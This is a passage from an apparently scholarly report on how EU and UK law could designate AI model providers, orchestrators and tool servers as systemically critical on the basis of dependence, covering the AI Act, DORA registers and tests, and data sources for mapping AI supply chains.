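Suppose the model in the example is an old one, well behind the frontier and trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Half the letting agencies in Europe and many payment firms rely on it through the three orchestrators. For the Commission to designate it because so much would stop if it failed, several things would have to be true in law.

Impact would have to be enough without advanced capability. The phrase "capabilities or an impact equivalent" in Article 51(1)(b) suggests that it is, though the drafting is awkward because the provision it refers back to mentions only capabilities. Recital 111, in the European Commission's text, adds the missing reference to impact. Under it, a model would count as systemic if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The annex also supports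 this reading, since criteria (f) and (g) would have little purpose if only capability mattered. That support is strong but not conclusive, because the criteria could still help decide between two models of similar ability, for example.

Dependence would also have to fit one of the seven criteria, because Article 52 requires the Commission to decide on the basis of Annex XIII. No criterion mentions how easily users could replace a model. But criterion (f) concerns high impact due to reach, and the Act doesn't define reach. The figure of 10,000 is only one way to establish high impact, so the Commission could try to prove it by other means, such as records of which services went down during past outages. That should work for a model that thousands of firms use through intermediaries. It would be harder for a model with 40 customers that each process payments for millions of people, unless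 reach includes the customers' customers.

The hardest condition comes from Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as risk "specific to" the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues argue that this definition governs every classification under Article 51, because otherwise a highly capable model would be classified as posing systemic risk even if it posed none. If they are right, the old model must also satisfy the definition.

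They identify three ways to read "specific":

- The type of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The level of risk, meaning probability combined with severity, must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
- The risk must come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if lesser models have them too. Writing text would qualify.

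Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second prevails. The Act identifies high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. The Commission takes the same view in its guidelines.

Their discussion of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, illustrates the second reading. They cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. A risk that shrinks as models improve is hardly specific to the most advanced ones. The remaining argument for treating it as specific to them is that an advanced model's errors are more convincing and so do more damage, which Hacker and colleagues consider a narrow basis at best.

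Outages raise the same problem. An old model's servers can fail as easily as a new one's, so an outage is no more likely with a frontier model. It might be more severe, because firms hand more of their work to a more capable model. That argument could bring dependence on a frontier model within the definition, but not dependence on an old model that half an industry uses. Under the second reading, then, dependence counts mainly for models that are usually in the class already because of their training compute.

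The third reading would include the old model, because the letting agencies depend on it for writing and planning, which the most advanced models can also do. The European Commission's publications give some support to both sides. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers published while the Code of Practice was still in draft, accepts that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. The Commission later issued guidelines, in July 2025, which it has said it will follow in enforcement. These describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

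Recital 111 can't settle the matter on its own, because in EU law a recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it. Its wording also supports both readings, since the sentence that offers reach as an alternative still attributes systemic risks to high capabilities.

The definition's closing words look more promising. The risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which fairly describes a failure that passes from a model to an orchestrator and on to 5,000 firms. The definition also requires a significant impact on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues criticize that requirement because discrimination and damage to democratic debate fit it badly, but lost business fits it very well. However, these conditions are cumulative, so an outage that satisfies both must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

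A decision to designate the old model only because others depend on it would therefore be open to a serious challenge in court. The Commission would have a stronger case for designating a model that is both close to the frontier and widely used, such as an unusually efficient one trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It could then base its argument on the model's capability and use dependence as evidence of how far the harm would spread.

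### What an amendment could change

The Commission can amend Annex XIII through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that it adopts under powers set out in the Act. In the European Commission's text, the power in Article 52 covers "specifying and updating the criteria". That would probably let the Commission settle the counting problem by specifying that criterion (f) includes businesses that use a model through an intermediary, and that a firm with three orchestrators counts once. A new criterion for how quickly users could switch to another model would be easier to challenge, because "updating" a list may not include adding a new idea to it.

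Article 51 lets the Commission adjust the compute threshold and supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities. Under Recital 111, these benchmarks and indicators could take into account how many users a model may affect. But they should also be strong predictors of capability, so a measure of dependence alone would fit poorly.

Neither power extends to Article 3. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act may change only the non-essential elements of a law, and the definition of systemic risk is hard to describe as non-essential. Even if the Commission showed under an amended annex that 15,000 firms rely on the old model, the provider could still reply that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. Changing the definition takes ordinary legislation, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other definitions in Article 3 but not this one.

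Article 51 classifies only general-purpose AI models, so tool servers and orchestrators are themselves excluded before the reach criteria apply. The Act treats a model as one component of an AI system, which also needs further parts such as a user interface. A payment service, or a gateway that forwards requests by fixed rules, may contain no model for the Commission to designate. If an orchestrator uses a general-purpose model to decide where each request goes, the Commission could in principle designate that model. The duties would then fall on the model's provider, which may be a different company from the orchestrator's, and the routing software would still not be designated.

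The European Commission says in its FAQ that the existing definitions are enough to cover agents, since an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system. Those definitions do bring the repair agent under the rules for AI systems, but the Commission can designate only the model inside it, not the agent as a whole.

The European Union's amendments did change who supervises some of these systems. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility, with certain exceptions, for AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. An orchestrator that qualifies as an AI system could therefore come under the AI Office if a model developer sells it and it runs on that developer's model. An independent competitor with the same number of customers would normally stay with national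 authorities, because the division depends on who owns the model and not on how many firms rely on the orchestrator.

### Whether the class should be wider

Hacker and colleagues support their objection to the Act's definition with examples of harm from models far from the frontier, including image generators that produce fake sexual pictures of real people and old AI systems in banks that fail repeatedly. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which an older model can drop out of the definition as new models raise the standard for "most advanced", even though its risks and users haven't changed. This is especially a problem for dependence, because businesses take months or years to build on a model, so reliance on it may well peak after newer models have surpassed it.

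They think the Digital Services Act handles this better, because a platform stays in its class as long as it has enough users, however old its technology. They would drop the reference to the most advanced models and separate what systemic risk is from which models should carry extra duties, two questions that the AI Act combines. Lawmakers could then define the risk broadly and still limit the duties by compute, benchmark results, release date or the provider's size.

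The main objection to a wider test is that it would bring in providers of weaker models and might dilute the focus on dangers from frontier capabilities, which some people regard as the most critical. Röttger and colleagues raise this objection even though they think a reach criterion is feasible. They add that the regulator would need two kinds of expertise, and that a test that emphasized bias could make the Act more contentious in places that regard bias as a political matter. They leave others to weigh these points.

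The worry about dilution is reasonable for an AI Office with about 40 people working on safety. If the Commission doubled their caseload by adding popular but harmless chatbots, they would have less time for a model that can plan a cyberattack. The worry is less persuasive against the approach of Hacker and colleagues, which allows a wide definition with narrow coverage. The third objection hardly applies to dependence, because an outage of a model that payment firms rely on involves neither bias nor politics.

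The better reason for caution is that the existing duties don't fit. Röttger and colleagues note that adversarial testing and protecting the model from theft mainly address frontier capabilities. Most of the other duties are general enough that they could cover bias, but they fit outages less well. Under Article 3, a disruption of critical infrastructure is a "serious incident" only if it is serious and irreversible. A failure that stopped card payments across half the Union for six hours might not qualify.

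## How financial regulators designate technology suppliers by dependence

The AI Act gives the Commission no secure way to designate an old model that half of Europe's letting agencies and many payment firms rely on. But the payment firms are also covered by the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and tests for dependence directly. DORA lets supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical based on how its failure would affect financial firms, regardless of how advanced its technology is.

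DORA covers suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT) services, and *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that these services include any AI system that supports a financial service. A model provider, an orchestrator or a cloud host could therefore be designated. The payment service in the repair example probably couldn't be, because it is normally a licensed financial firm, which DORA exempts from designation as a supplier.

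### The registers

Article 28 of DORA requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for ICT services and to mark the ones that support "critical or important functions", meaning those whose disruption would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. National supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets.

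For services that support a critical function, firms also use the standard templates to report which subcontractors underpin the service and each one's position in the chain. The firm rates how hard the supplier would be to replace and how badly the firm would suffer if the service stopped, and states whether it has an exit plan. These ratings are rough link weights, with grades such as low, medium and high instead of a number between 0 and 1.

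Suppose a bank buys an agent from a software company, and the agent runs on an OpenAI model hosted by Microsoft. If the agent supports a critical function, the register should show the software company first, with Microsoft and OpenAI further down the chain. But the bank can only report what it knows, and its supplier may not have told it whose model the agent uses.

### The numerical tests

The criteria for designation are in Article 31 of DORA, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns them into a two-step assessment. In the first step, a supplier must pass every one of these tests:

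| Test | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|
| Share of the market | Customers that make up at least 10% of the firms in one category of financial firm and hold at least 10% of that category's assets |
| Important banks | One global systemically important bank, three other systemically important banks, or one of the latter with a score above 3,000 |
| Other important firms | One systemic clearing house, securities depository, trading venue or trade repository, or three other systemic non-banks |
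| Substitutability | At least 10% of the firms in a category have no alternative with the required capacity, or would find it highly difficult to move |

The categories are kinds of firm, such as banks, insurers or payment institutions. A customer counts only if the service supports one of its critical or important functions. The scores of all banks in a country add up to 10,000, so a bank that scores 3,000 has roughly 30% of its national market.

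In an invented example, the EU has 200 payment institutions with total assets of €50 billion. A model provider supports critical functions at 30 of them, which together hold €8 billion. It therefore serves 15% of the firms (30/200), which hold 16% of the assets (8/50), so it passes the first test. One global bank and one large clearing house also rely on it, which is enough to pass the next two tests.

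The 10% in the substitutability test is a share of all 200 institutions, not of the provider's 30 customers, so the test is harder to pass than it looks. At least 20 of those customers, or two thirds, must be unable to switch easily. If only 12 are, the share is 6%, and the provider fails unless it passes in another category. A supplier with 80 customers would also need 20 that cannot switch easily, which is only a quarter of its customers.

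An orchestrator could change the outcome if 18 of the 30 institutions reach the model through its gateway, and the gateway can send their requests to a rival model the same afternoon. The model provider's count then drops to 12, too few to meet the test. That result seems correct, because the institutions may now depend on the gateway instead, and the gateway could face the same tests.

But the test can also make a market look safer than it is. Each institution judges its alternatives separately when it fills in its register, and it can't know who else would be switching. All 30 might name the same rival, which could have room for any one of them but far too few chips to take on all 30 in the same week.

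Because a supplier must pass every test, a literal reading of the regulation also excludes a supplier that every large European bank relies on if too few systemically important non-banks use it.

Suppliers that pass all the tests go on to a second step, in which supervisors use judgement rather than thresholds. They consider how badly firms would suffer if the service stopped, how critical the service is to the firms' work, and whether real alternatives exist. They also consider whether the supplier depends on the same subcontractors as others, and whether the important institutions that use it depend on one another. The European Commission wants supervisors to assess a corporate group as a whole and to include subcontractors, so that a company can't avoid designation by splitting its contracts among subsidiaries or selling through a reseller.

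The supervisors then notify the supplier, which has six weeks to send a reasoned statement in reply, and make their decision.

### The first list

The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) announced their first designations of critical third-party providers (CTPPs) on 18 November 2025. Their *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 suppliers. Four are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Equinix and InterXion run data centres, and Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange run networks. Six more, including Accenture and IBM, mainly provide IT services. The remaining four, Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk, and SAP, sell data or business software.

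No specialist AI developer is on the list. The 10% test for number of banks counts only banks that use a supplier for critical functions, so a bank that uses a model to draft emails doesn't count. The supervisors also collected the registers for this list in spring 2025, when fewer banks had put AI into critical functions. If every use counted, the largest model developers would probably pass the test easily, since nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Some banks also buy their models through a cloud company. A bank that uses Gemini through Google Cloud already has a designated supplier, but supervisors designated Google for its cloud hosting.

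DORA requires the supervisors to update the list every year, but they did not appear to have published a new one by early December 2026. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also took the remarks as a sign that DORA could eventually reach these companies, though the officials set no timetable.

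Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. DORA allows a supplier to request designation, and a developer might do so to reassure banks that are nervous about relying on a young company.

Designation lets supervisors demand information, inspect suppliers and issue recommendations, but their power over foreign companies is less certain. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The same would be true of American AI developers. DORA addresses this by acting through the suppliers' customers. Financial firms may keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary in the Union within 12 months, and national supervisors can, as a last resort,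 order firms to suspend their use of a service.

### The British version

The United Kingdom uses fewer numerical criteria. Its Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if disruption to the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury (2024) takes its criteria from section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which contains no percentages. Under that section, the Treasury must consider how much essential activities rely on the services, and the number and types of firms that use them.

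Designation usually starts with a recommendation from the financial regulators. The supplier can then make formal representations, and the Treasury decides within three months of the end of the representation period, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. The Treasury also tells the supplier which of its services are "material", because stricter rules apply to those.

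The first four UK designations took effect on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names companies in the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups. Three of these legal entities are also on the EU's list, which includes Oracle through its Dutch subsidiary. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* mentions an October 2025 cloud outage that affected numerous financial firms and showed how much they depended on a few suppliers.

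None of the four is a specialist AI developer. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the first designations but thought the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use grows. The law sets no limit on the number of designations, but the Treasury has told the committee that it intends to designate "only a small number" of suppliers, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*.

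The model provider in the invented example fell short of DORA's substitutability test, at 6%. British regulators could still designate it if they were worried enough about the 12 institutions that couldn't switch. The drawback of this discretion is that a supplier can't work out in advance whether it qualifies.

### Where model providers fit

*The AI Resilience Gap*, which appeared in the same month as the British designations, proposes that financial firms sort their own AI dependencies by how critical each component is and what would happen without it. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model in reasonable time, "degradable" if staff or simpler software could take over at a lower standard, and "irreducible" if the service would stop. Components that are both critical and irreducible get the most attention.

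In one of the paper's examples, a firm uses a single model provider for a customer-service assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these is critical by itself, but all of them would stop together if the provider failed, so the paper treats the provider as a candidate for designation. DORA's first step would not count this firm's dependence on the provider if the firm had marked none of the functions as critical. The paper's argument is stronger, because general-purpose models are unusually likely to spread through a company in many small uses, and a test that examines each function separately will underestimate the company's dependence on them.

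The paper also gives a reason to distrust what firms report about substitutability. Many firms say that people could take over if the AI failed. In another of the paper's examples, a firm replaces its fixed rules for screening payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules. If the firm's register still lists the rules as the fallback, the model looks replaceable when it isn't. The paper recommends that firms rehearse their fallbacks, and a supervisor could ask for the date of the last rehearsal.

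Gradual errors are harder to fit into either regime. The paper describes a credit model that starts to misjudge applicants after the firm moves into a new market, while every measure of uptime stays normal. DORA's criterion for systemic impact mentions the quality of financial services, but supervisors measure that impact by what would happen if the supplier discontinued its service. A supplier would get a low rating if its customers could do without it for a day, even if its model could give them wrong results without their noticing.

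### How supervisors score banks

DORA's tests for important customers rely on lists that bank supervisors have already drawn up. The global list uses a method from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. The method scores each bank on five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity.

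The categories contain 13 indicators. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. A bank might have 2% of the total for size, 1% for cross-border activity, 1.5% for interconnectedness, 4% for substitutability and 0.5% for complexity. Its average is 1.8%, or 180 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The cut-off is 130 basis points, so this bank joins the list and must hold extra capital.

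The interconnectedness category uses only the totals of what the bank has lent to other financial institutions, what it owes them, and the securities it has issued. These totals don't identify the bank's counterparties, so they don't measure its place in a network.

Suppose two banks each owe €10 billion to other banks and repay nothing when they fail. The first borrowed €1 billion from each of ten banks that have €5 billion of capital each. Each lender loses a fifth of its capital and survives, so the losses stop at €10 billion. The second borrowed all €10 billion from one bank with €8 billion of capital, so that bank fails too. If that lender owes €6 billion to others and also repays nothing, the losses reach €16 billion. The two borrowers score the same on how much they owe, but a network measure such as DebtRank would rank the second higher.

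Scoring banks on indicators misses these second-round effects, but it is much simpler for supervisors. Scoring 80 banks on 13 indicators takes 1,040 figures, while a full map of what each bank owes the others could take up to 80 × 79 = 6,320. A bank can also check its own score and see which activity it would have to shrink to lower it. Under a network measure, its rank could change because of a loan it doesn't know about between two other banks.

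Totals probably work fairly well for banks, since a bank with very large debts to other banks is likely to be near the centre of the network. They would work less well for AI agents, because thousands of firms can send every request through a gateway that has modest revenue and a small staff.

Averaging scores across categories, with a cap on one of them, can miss a supplier that much of the market depends on. The Basel Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 basis points, because a few banks that dominate payments and custody would otherwise get most of their total score from it. If a payment tool server were scored the same way, with half the market in the substitutability category and 0.1% in each of the other four, it would average 1,008 basis points without the cap. With the cap, it would score (4 × 10 + 500) / 5 = 108, which is below the cut-off.

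DORA avoids this problem by assessing a supplier on the size and importance of its customers rather than on the supplier's own size. This accounts for one link in the dependency network, because a supplier matters more if the firms that rely on it matter more. A full network measure would also rate those firms by the importance of their own customers, and so on. In the second step of DORA's assessment, supervisors can consider the ways important institutions depend on one another, but only as a matter of judgement and only for suppliers that passed the first step.

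### What a regulator of AI agents could copy

Much of DORA's procedure would work outside finance with few changes. A letting agency, for example, could classify boiler repairs as a critical function and writing advertisements as an ordinary one. A regulator could count indirect use, treat a corporate group as one supplier, hear the supplier's case and publish a list of the suppliers it designates.

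The same data would be much harder to get for AI. Financial firms file registers because they need a licence to operate and their supervisors can punish them if they refuse. Nobody has that power over letting agencies, shops and law firms as a group. The AI Office can question model providers, but a provider knows who its direct customers are, not how much of their work would stop without its models.

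DORA's percentages also need a denominator. Supervisors license the EU's payment institutions, so they know how many there are and what assets they hold. A regulator applying a 10% test to businesses that use AI agents would first have to decide which businesses to group together, and then count them.

A regulator would also need to know which customers matter most. Outside finance, EU governments already identify critical operators in sectors such as energy, transport and health under other laws, so it could start by asking which AI services those operators use. That would cover hospitals and power companies but leave out the letting agencies, which matter only in large numbers.

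Financial supervisors could still designate the old model's provider because of the payment firms alone, if enough of those firms used the model for critical functions and the provider passed the other tests. They would oversee the services it supplies to financial firms. The letting agencies would benefit where they share servers with those firms, but they would have no protection if the provider restored service to its financial customers first.

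## Mapping who depends on whom, and the data this takes

In 2023, Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, launched a public map of AI models and products that it hoped would help answer, among other questions, which products would be affected if OpenAI's programming interface went down. No public source can yet answer that in full. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, found no official statistics on the industry and noted that its leading private laboratories had no duty to disclose anything. They built an index from more than 60 scattered sources, but it covers only the chips, energy, staff, money and data that go into models, not the firms that depend on them.

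### What counts as a node

Anyone mapping a dependency network has to choose whether its nodes are model versions, services or firms. The choice matters for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures model hosts and routes requests to them, over the last three months of 2025. Of the 29 hosts it listed, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Hosts differed in speed, in how much text they accepted at once and in how they reported errors. If one of the 23 goes down, its customers lose the model, but the other 22 can still provide it. A map with a single node for DeepSeek-V3 would wrongly show the customers of all 23 losing it together.

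Using firms as nodes creates a similar problem. Google develops models, hosts other companies' models and runs a gateway, and a gateway outage would not necessarily stop the other two activities.

The best node is therefore a service that a customer could lose separately from others, such as one model offered by one host. Li and colleagues define a service more narrowly, by its model variant, host, interface, text limit, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. That suits a study of performance, but a regulator doesn't want a new node whenever a price changes. The regulator can label each node with its firm and model version, then add up the nodes by firm when it designates, because duties fall on firms.

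Many sources are too vague for this. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, an AI system that traces which models and datasets developers used to make other models. A technical paper might mention "Olmo 3 32B" where the code points to one particular release. ModSleuth keeps the vague name as a parent of the precise ones and attaches each claim to the most specific name the evidence supports. A regulator could do the same with a bank's entry that reads only "GPT", instead of guessing the version.

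### Three failures that follow different links

A link means that one service loses some of its function when another fails. Which services are linked depends on what goes wrong.

When a model goes offline, the outage spreads to systems that call it, but not to models it only helped to train. The letting agency's repair agent calls a model several times for each boiler, so the agent stops almost as soon as the model does. ModSleuth traced some of the training data of DR Tulu, an open research model, back to Claude Sonnet 3.7, but DR Tulu would keep running if every Claude model went offline.

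A faulty update affects only the customers who use the updated version. If a provider releases a version that misreads dates, customers who always call the latest version get the fault that day, while those who have set their systems to use an older version don't. The second group may be large, since Li and colleagues found that customers kept using older models such as Qwen2.5-72B long after their successors came out. With open models, a flaw in the original weights is present at every host that copied them and often in models derived from them, and correcting the original doesn't correct the copies.

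An attacker who takes over a service can do whatever that service is allowed to do, so the harm from a compromise depends on the service's permissions. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the official registry of tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose code runs with the user's credentials and access to the user's files. He scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found 98 that appeared to pass a caller's own credential on to another service. Manual checks of a sample suggested that about four in five of these findings were real. A tool server that an agent calls once a month can therefore be a very serious dependency in a break-in, even if an outage of that server would do little harm.

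### The record that one link needs

A link record needs enough information to cover all three failures. The example below uses invented figures for the link from the model provider to the company that makes the repair agent, which serves 200 letting agencies.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier and service | Model provider; its general-purpose model on European servers |
| User and service | Agent's maker; the repair agent |
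| Function served | Choosing each step of a repair |
| Call volume | 12,000 a day |
| Share of function lost | 0.9 |
| Time to failover | 4 hours, to a second provider's model |
| Tested fallback | Yes, last rehearsed 14 September 2026 |
| Version in use | Fixed on the March 2026 release |
| Model lineage | Provider's own base model |
| Permissions | Reads tenants' messages; cannot make payments |
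| Subcontractors | One cloud host |
| Date of record | 1 December 2026 |

The share of function lost is the link weight. It needs a separate entry from the time to failover because the damage depends on both. With a link weight of 0.9, the agent's maker would lose 0.9 × 24 = 21.6 hours' worth of work in a 24-hour outage with no fallback. If it can switch to an equally good model after four hours, it loses 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 hours' worth. The date of the last rehearsal indicates how reliable the four-hour estimate is, and a cautious regulator would treat an unrehearsed fallback as no fallback.

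Nobody can fill in this record alone. The model provider can find the call volume in its logs and the cloud host in its contracts, but only the agent's maker can judge how much of the agent's work would stop without the model.

A blank field can mean either that a dependency doesn't exist or that it hasn't been disclosed. In *Ecosystem Graphs* (2024), Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues say that in the Stanford map they enter "None" when they looked for something and found nothing, and "Unknown" when the information must exist but isn't public. A missing host for a hosted model is therefore unknown, because every hosted model has one, but a missing fallback may mean there is no fallback.

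### What financial firms already file

The registers that EU financial firms keep under DORA come closest to this record. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (European Commission, 2024) contains the templates. Firms identify suppliers by standard company codes and state which company receives each subcontractor's service, so a supervisor can rebuild the supply chain. They also rate substitutability and impact, enter a target recovery time in hours, and state whether they have identified another supplier.

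The form has no fields for call volume, model version, lineage, permissions or the date of the last rehearsal, although it does have one for the date of the supplier's last audit. Each firm also defines the impact grades itself, so one bank's "high" could be another's "medium". To turn the grades into link weights, a regulator would have to decide whether "high" means 0.6 or 0.95.

The templates sort services into 19 types, none of which is AI. A bank would probably file a hosted model under cloud software or cloud platforms, along with its email and payroll systems. A supervisor can find well-known developers by searching for their names but could easily miss a small company whose agent runs on one of their models. The registers list contracts, so a free tool server that an employee installed from a public registry may never appear.

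Even licensed firms with strict supervisors have struggled to produce clean data. ESMA's *The ESAs’ Dry Run exercise shows the goal of reporting of registers* (2024) reports that 6.5% of the registers passed every quality check in a trial with almost 1,000 firms. Half of the rest failed fewer than five of the 116 checks, so many of the errors were probably easy to fix. Supervisors were able to designate suppliers from the following year's registers, but content quality is still a concern. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*, the European Banking Authority added a further review in 2026, after which firms might have to submit their registers again.

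Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) describes a statement by supervisors on the risks that frontier models pose to financial firms, which should make AI more visible in these registers. Incident reports can help supervisors check the entries, for example when a bank reports an outage at a supplier that its register doesn't list. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026) notes that almost a third of major incidents began with a failure at a third party, a group that includes other financial firms as well as technology suppliers.

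### Public maps of models

Outside finance, researchers have to work from what companies choose to publish. By 2024, Bommasani and colleagues had documented 568 assets (112 datasets, 359 models and 97 applications) from 117 organisations. Their map links each asset to the ones it was built from, which makes hubs such as ChatGPT easy to see. The UK's competition authority used the map to study the market instead of building its own database.

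The map's main weakness for designation is that it includes few applications, which are where people lose work when a model they depend on fails. The team adds assets that are prominent, influential or typical of a larger group, so a little-known payment tool would probably be left out. The links are also unweighted, so they don't show how heavily one asset depends on another. Many products advertise "generative AI" or the name of a model company without specifying the model, and Bommasani and colleagues call these undisclosed links the "dark matter" of the supply chain. The map also merges all the models in a family into one node, so it can't show who would receive a faulty update.

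Hugging Face offers far more data, but of a narrower kind. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranged 1.86 million of the site's models into family trees, with a link from each parent to its children. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) has a workable rule that counts a model as a child if it was made by further training or compressing another model's weights, or by merging them with others. Sharing only the design or the code isn't enough.

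Most models in these trees descend from a small number of base models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) analysed 109,211 models and found that 90.1% of them descended from 161 base models, each with more than 100 descendants. A hidden flaw in one of the 161 could therefore appear in many of its descendants.

The information comes from whoever uploads a model, and much of it is missing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) could identify a task, such as text generation, for only 49.2% of the models it collected. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) looked for the parents of derived models by searching their description pages for model names, and the names included the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. The benchmark had removed the structured header in which uploaders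 can name the parent, so the true gap is smaller.

A model can depend on other models for its training data as well as its weights. Starting from four model releases, Adhikesaven and colleagues used ModSleuth to find 1,060 dependencies, including models that had written, filtered or scanned the training data. Some chains were eight steps long, and the developers hadn't known about some of the dependencies. The real number is probably higher, because ModSleuth uses only official documents. The links it finds could help a regulator trace a bias or a hidden flaw, though how much of a flaw survives eight steps is an open question.

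Lineage has little bearing on outages and doesn't measure use. Ranked by number of derivatives, a base model with 5,000 abandoned hobbyist derivatives would come far above one that has none but runs in 200 hospitals. The hub's family trees also leave out the GPT, Claude and Gemini models behind nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index, because the models' developers don't release the weights.

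### Tool servers and the packages inside them

Counts of MCP tool servers vary widely. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found 8,401 valid projects in six marketplaces and classed more than half of the projects as low-value or abandoned. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) covered six registries, the largest of which contributed more than 20,000 servers. Kraishan puts the paper's total at 67,057 entries. His own census of the official registry in August 2026 found 21,643 servers. The counts can't be added because the same server can appear in several registries and some entries aren't working servers.

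The official registry contains some data on dependencies. Of its 72,606 version records, 73.1% name the software packages that the server needs and 35.9% give the internet address where it runs. A regulator could use these to find servers that share a host or a package and are therefore exposed to the same failures. But the registry doesn't record which agents call a server, so a regulator couldn't use it to distinguish a server that supports 3,000 businesses from one that its author tried once.

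Any map made from the registry also goes out of date quickly. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address, and the median gap between such changes was a day. In 370 cases, the server kept its name but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record the definitions of a server's tools, so a developer can change what a tool does without the change appearing there.

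A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, gives a better view of the packages. Bommasani and colleagues cite the US government's work on these lists as an inspiration for their map. Kraishan cites earlier research that found a small set of maintainers accounted for much of the risk in npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. Risk may be similarly concentrated among tool servers, since *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* reports "supply-chain monocultures" among them.

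Bills of materials are useful for tracing faulty updates and compromises if they are current. Kraishan's scanner flagged 425 servers whose code didn't specify an exact version of some package, so the list could be wrong after the next installation. Bills of materials are much less useful for outages. A payment service that the repair agent calls over the internet isn't part of the agent, so it wouldn't be listed. OpenAI's client library might be listed, but many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the library alone isn't enough to identify whose model the agent uses.

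### Traffic and what it leaves out

Gateways handle actual calls, which makes them the best public source for call volume. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, uses data from the gateway OpenRouter. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models handled over half of open-model traffic. By the end of the study, a year later, no open model handled more than 25% of that traffic.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) also uses OpenRouter data and comes closer to measuring dependence. In the latest month it covers, only 35.8% of applications used two or more models, which suggests that most have no second model in regular use. They may still be able to switch easily, because a developer using a gateway like OpenRouter can often change models by editing one line of code. Those applications may depend more on OpenRouter than on any of the models it offers.

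In the same study, concentration among model developers rose by 72% when usage was weighted by dollars instead of tokens. A cheap model that summarises millions of web pages can account for most of the tokens even when businesses depend more on an expensive one.

Results also differ between gateways. On AI Ping, Li and colleagues found that one family of models had 32.0% of the displayed demand, and the top five of 16 families had 87.4%. They warn that this is a sample and doesn't show global market shares. The same limit applies to OpenRouter's figures, since a bank that buys a model through its cloud contract appears in neither dataset.

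Firms that run models on their own machines are missing too. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) searched for servers left open to the internet that were running Ollama, a program for self-hosting models. It found them on 4,465 networks, the ten largest of which accounted for 42.1% of the observations. The search could not detect properly secured servers, so the full extent of self-hosting is unknown.

Some resellers hide where they send customers' requests or don't bother to disclose it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Several had no verifiable company registration, and one with a partial record disclosed little about where it sent requests. A customer of such a service couldn't fill in the subcontractor field even if the law required it.

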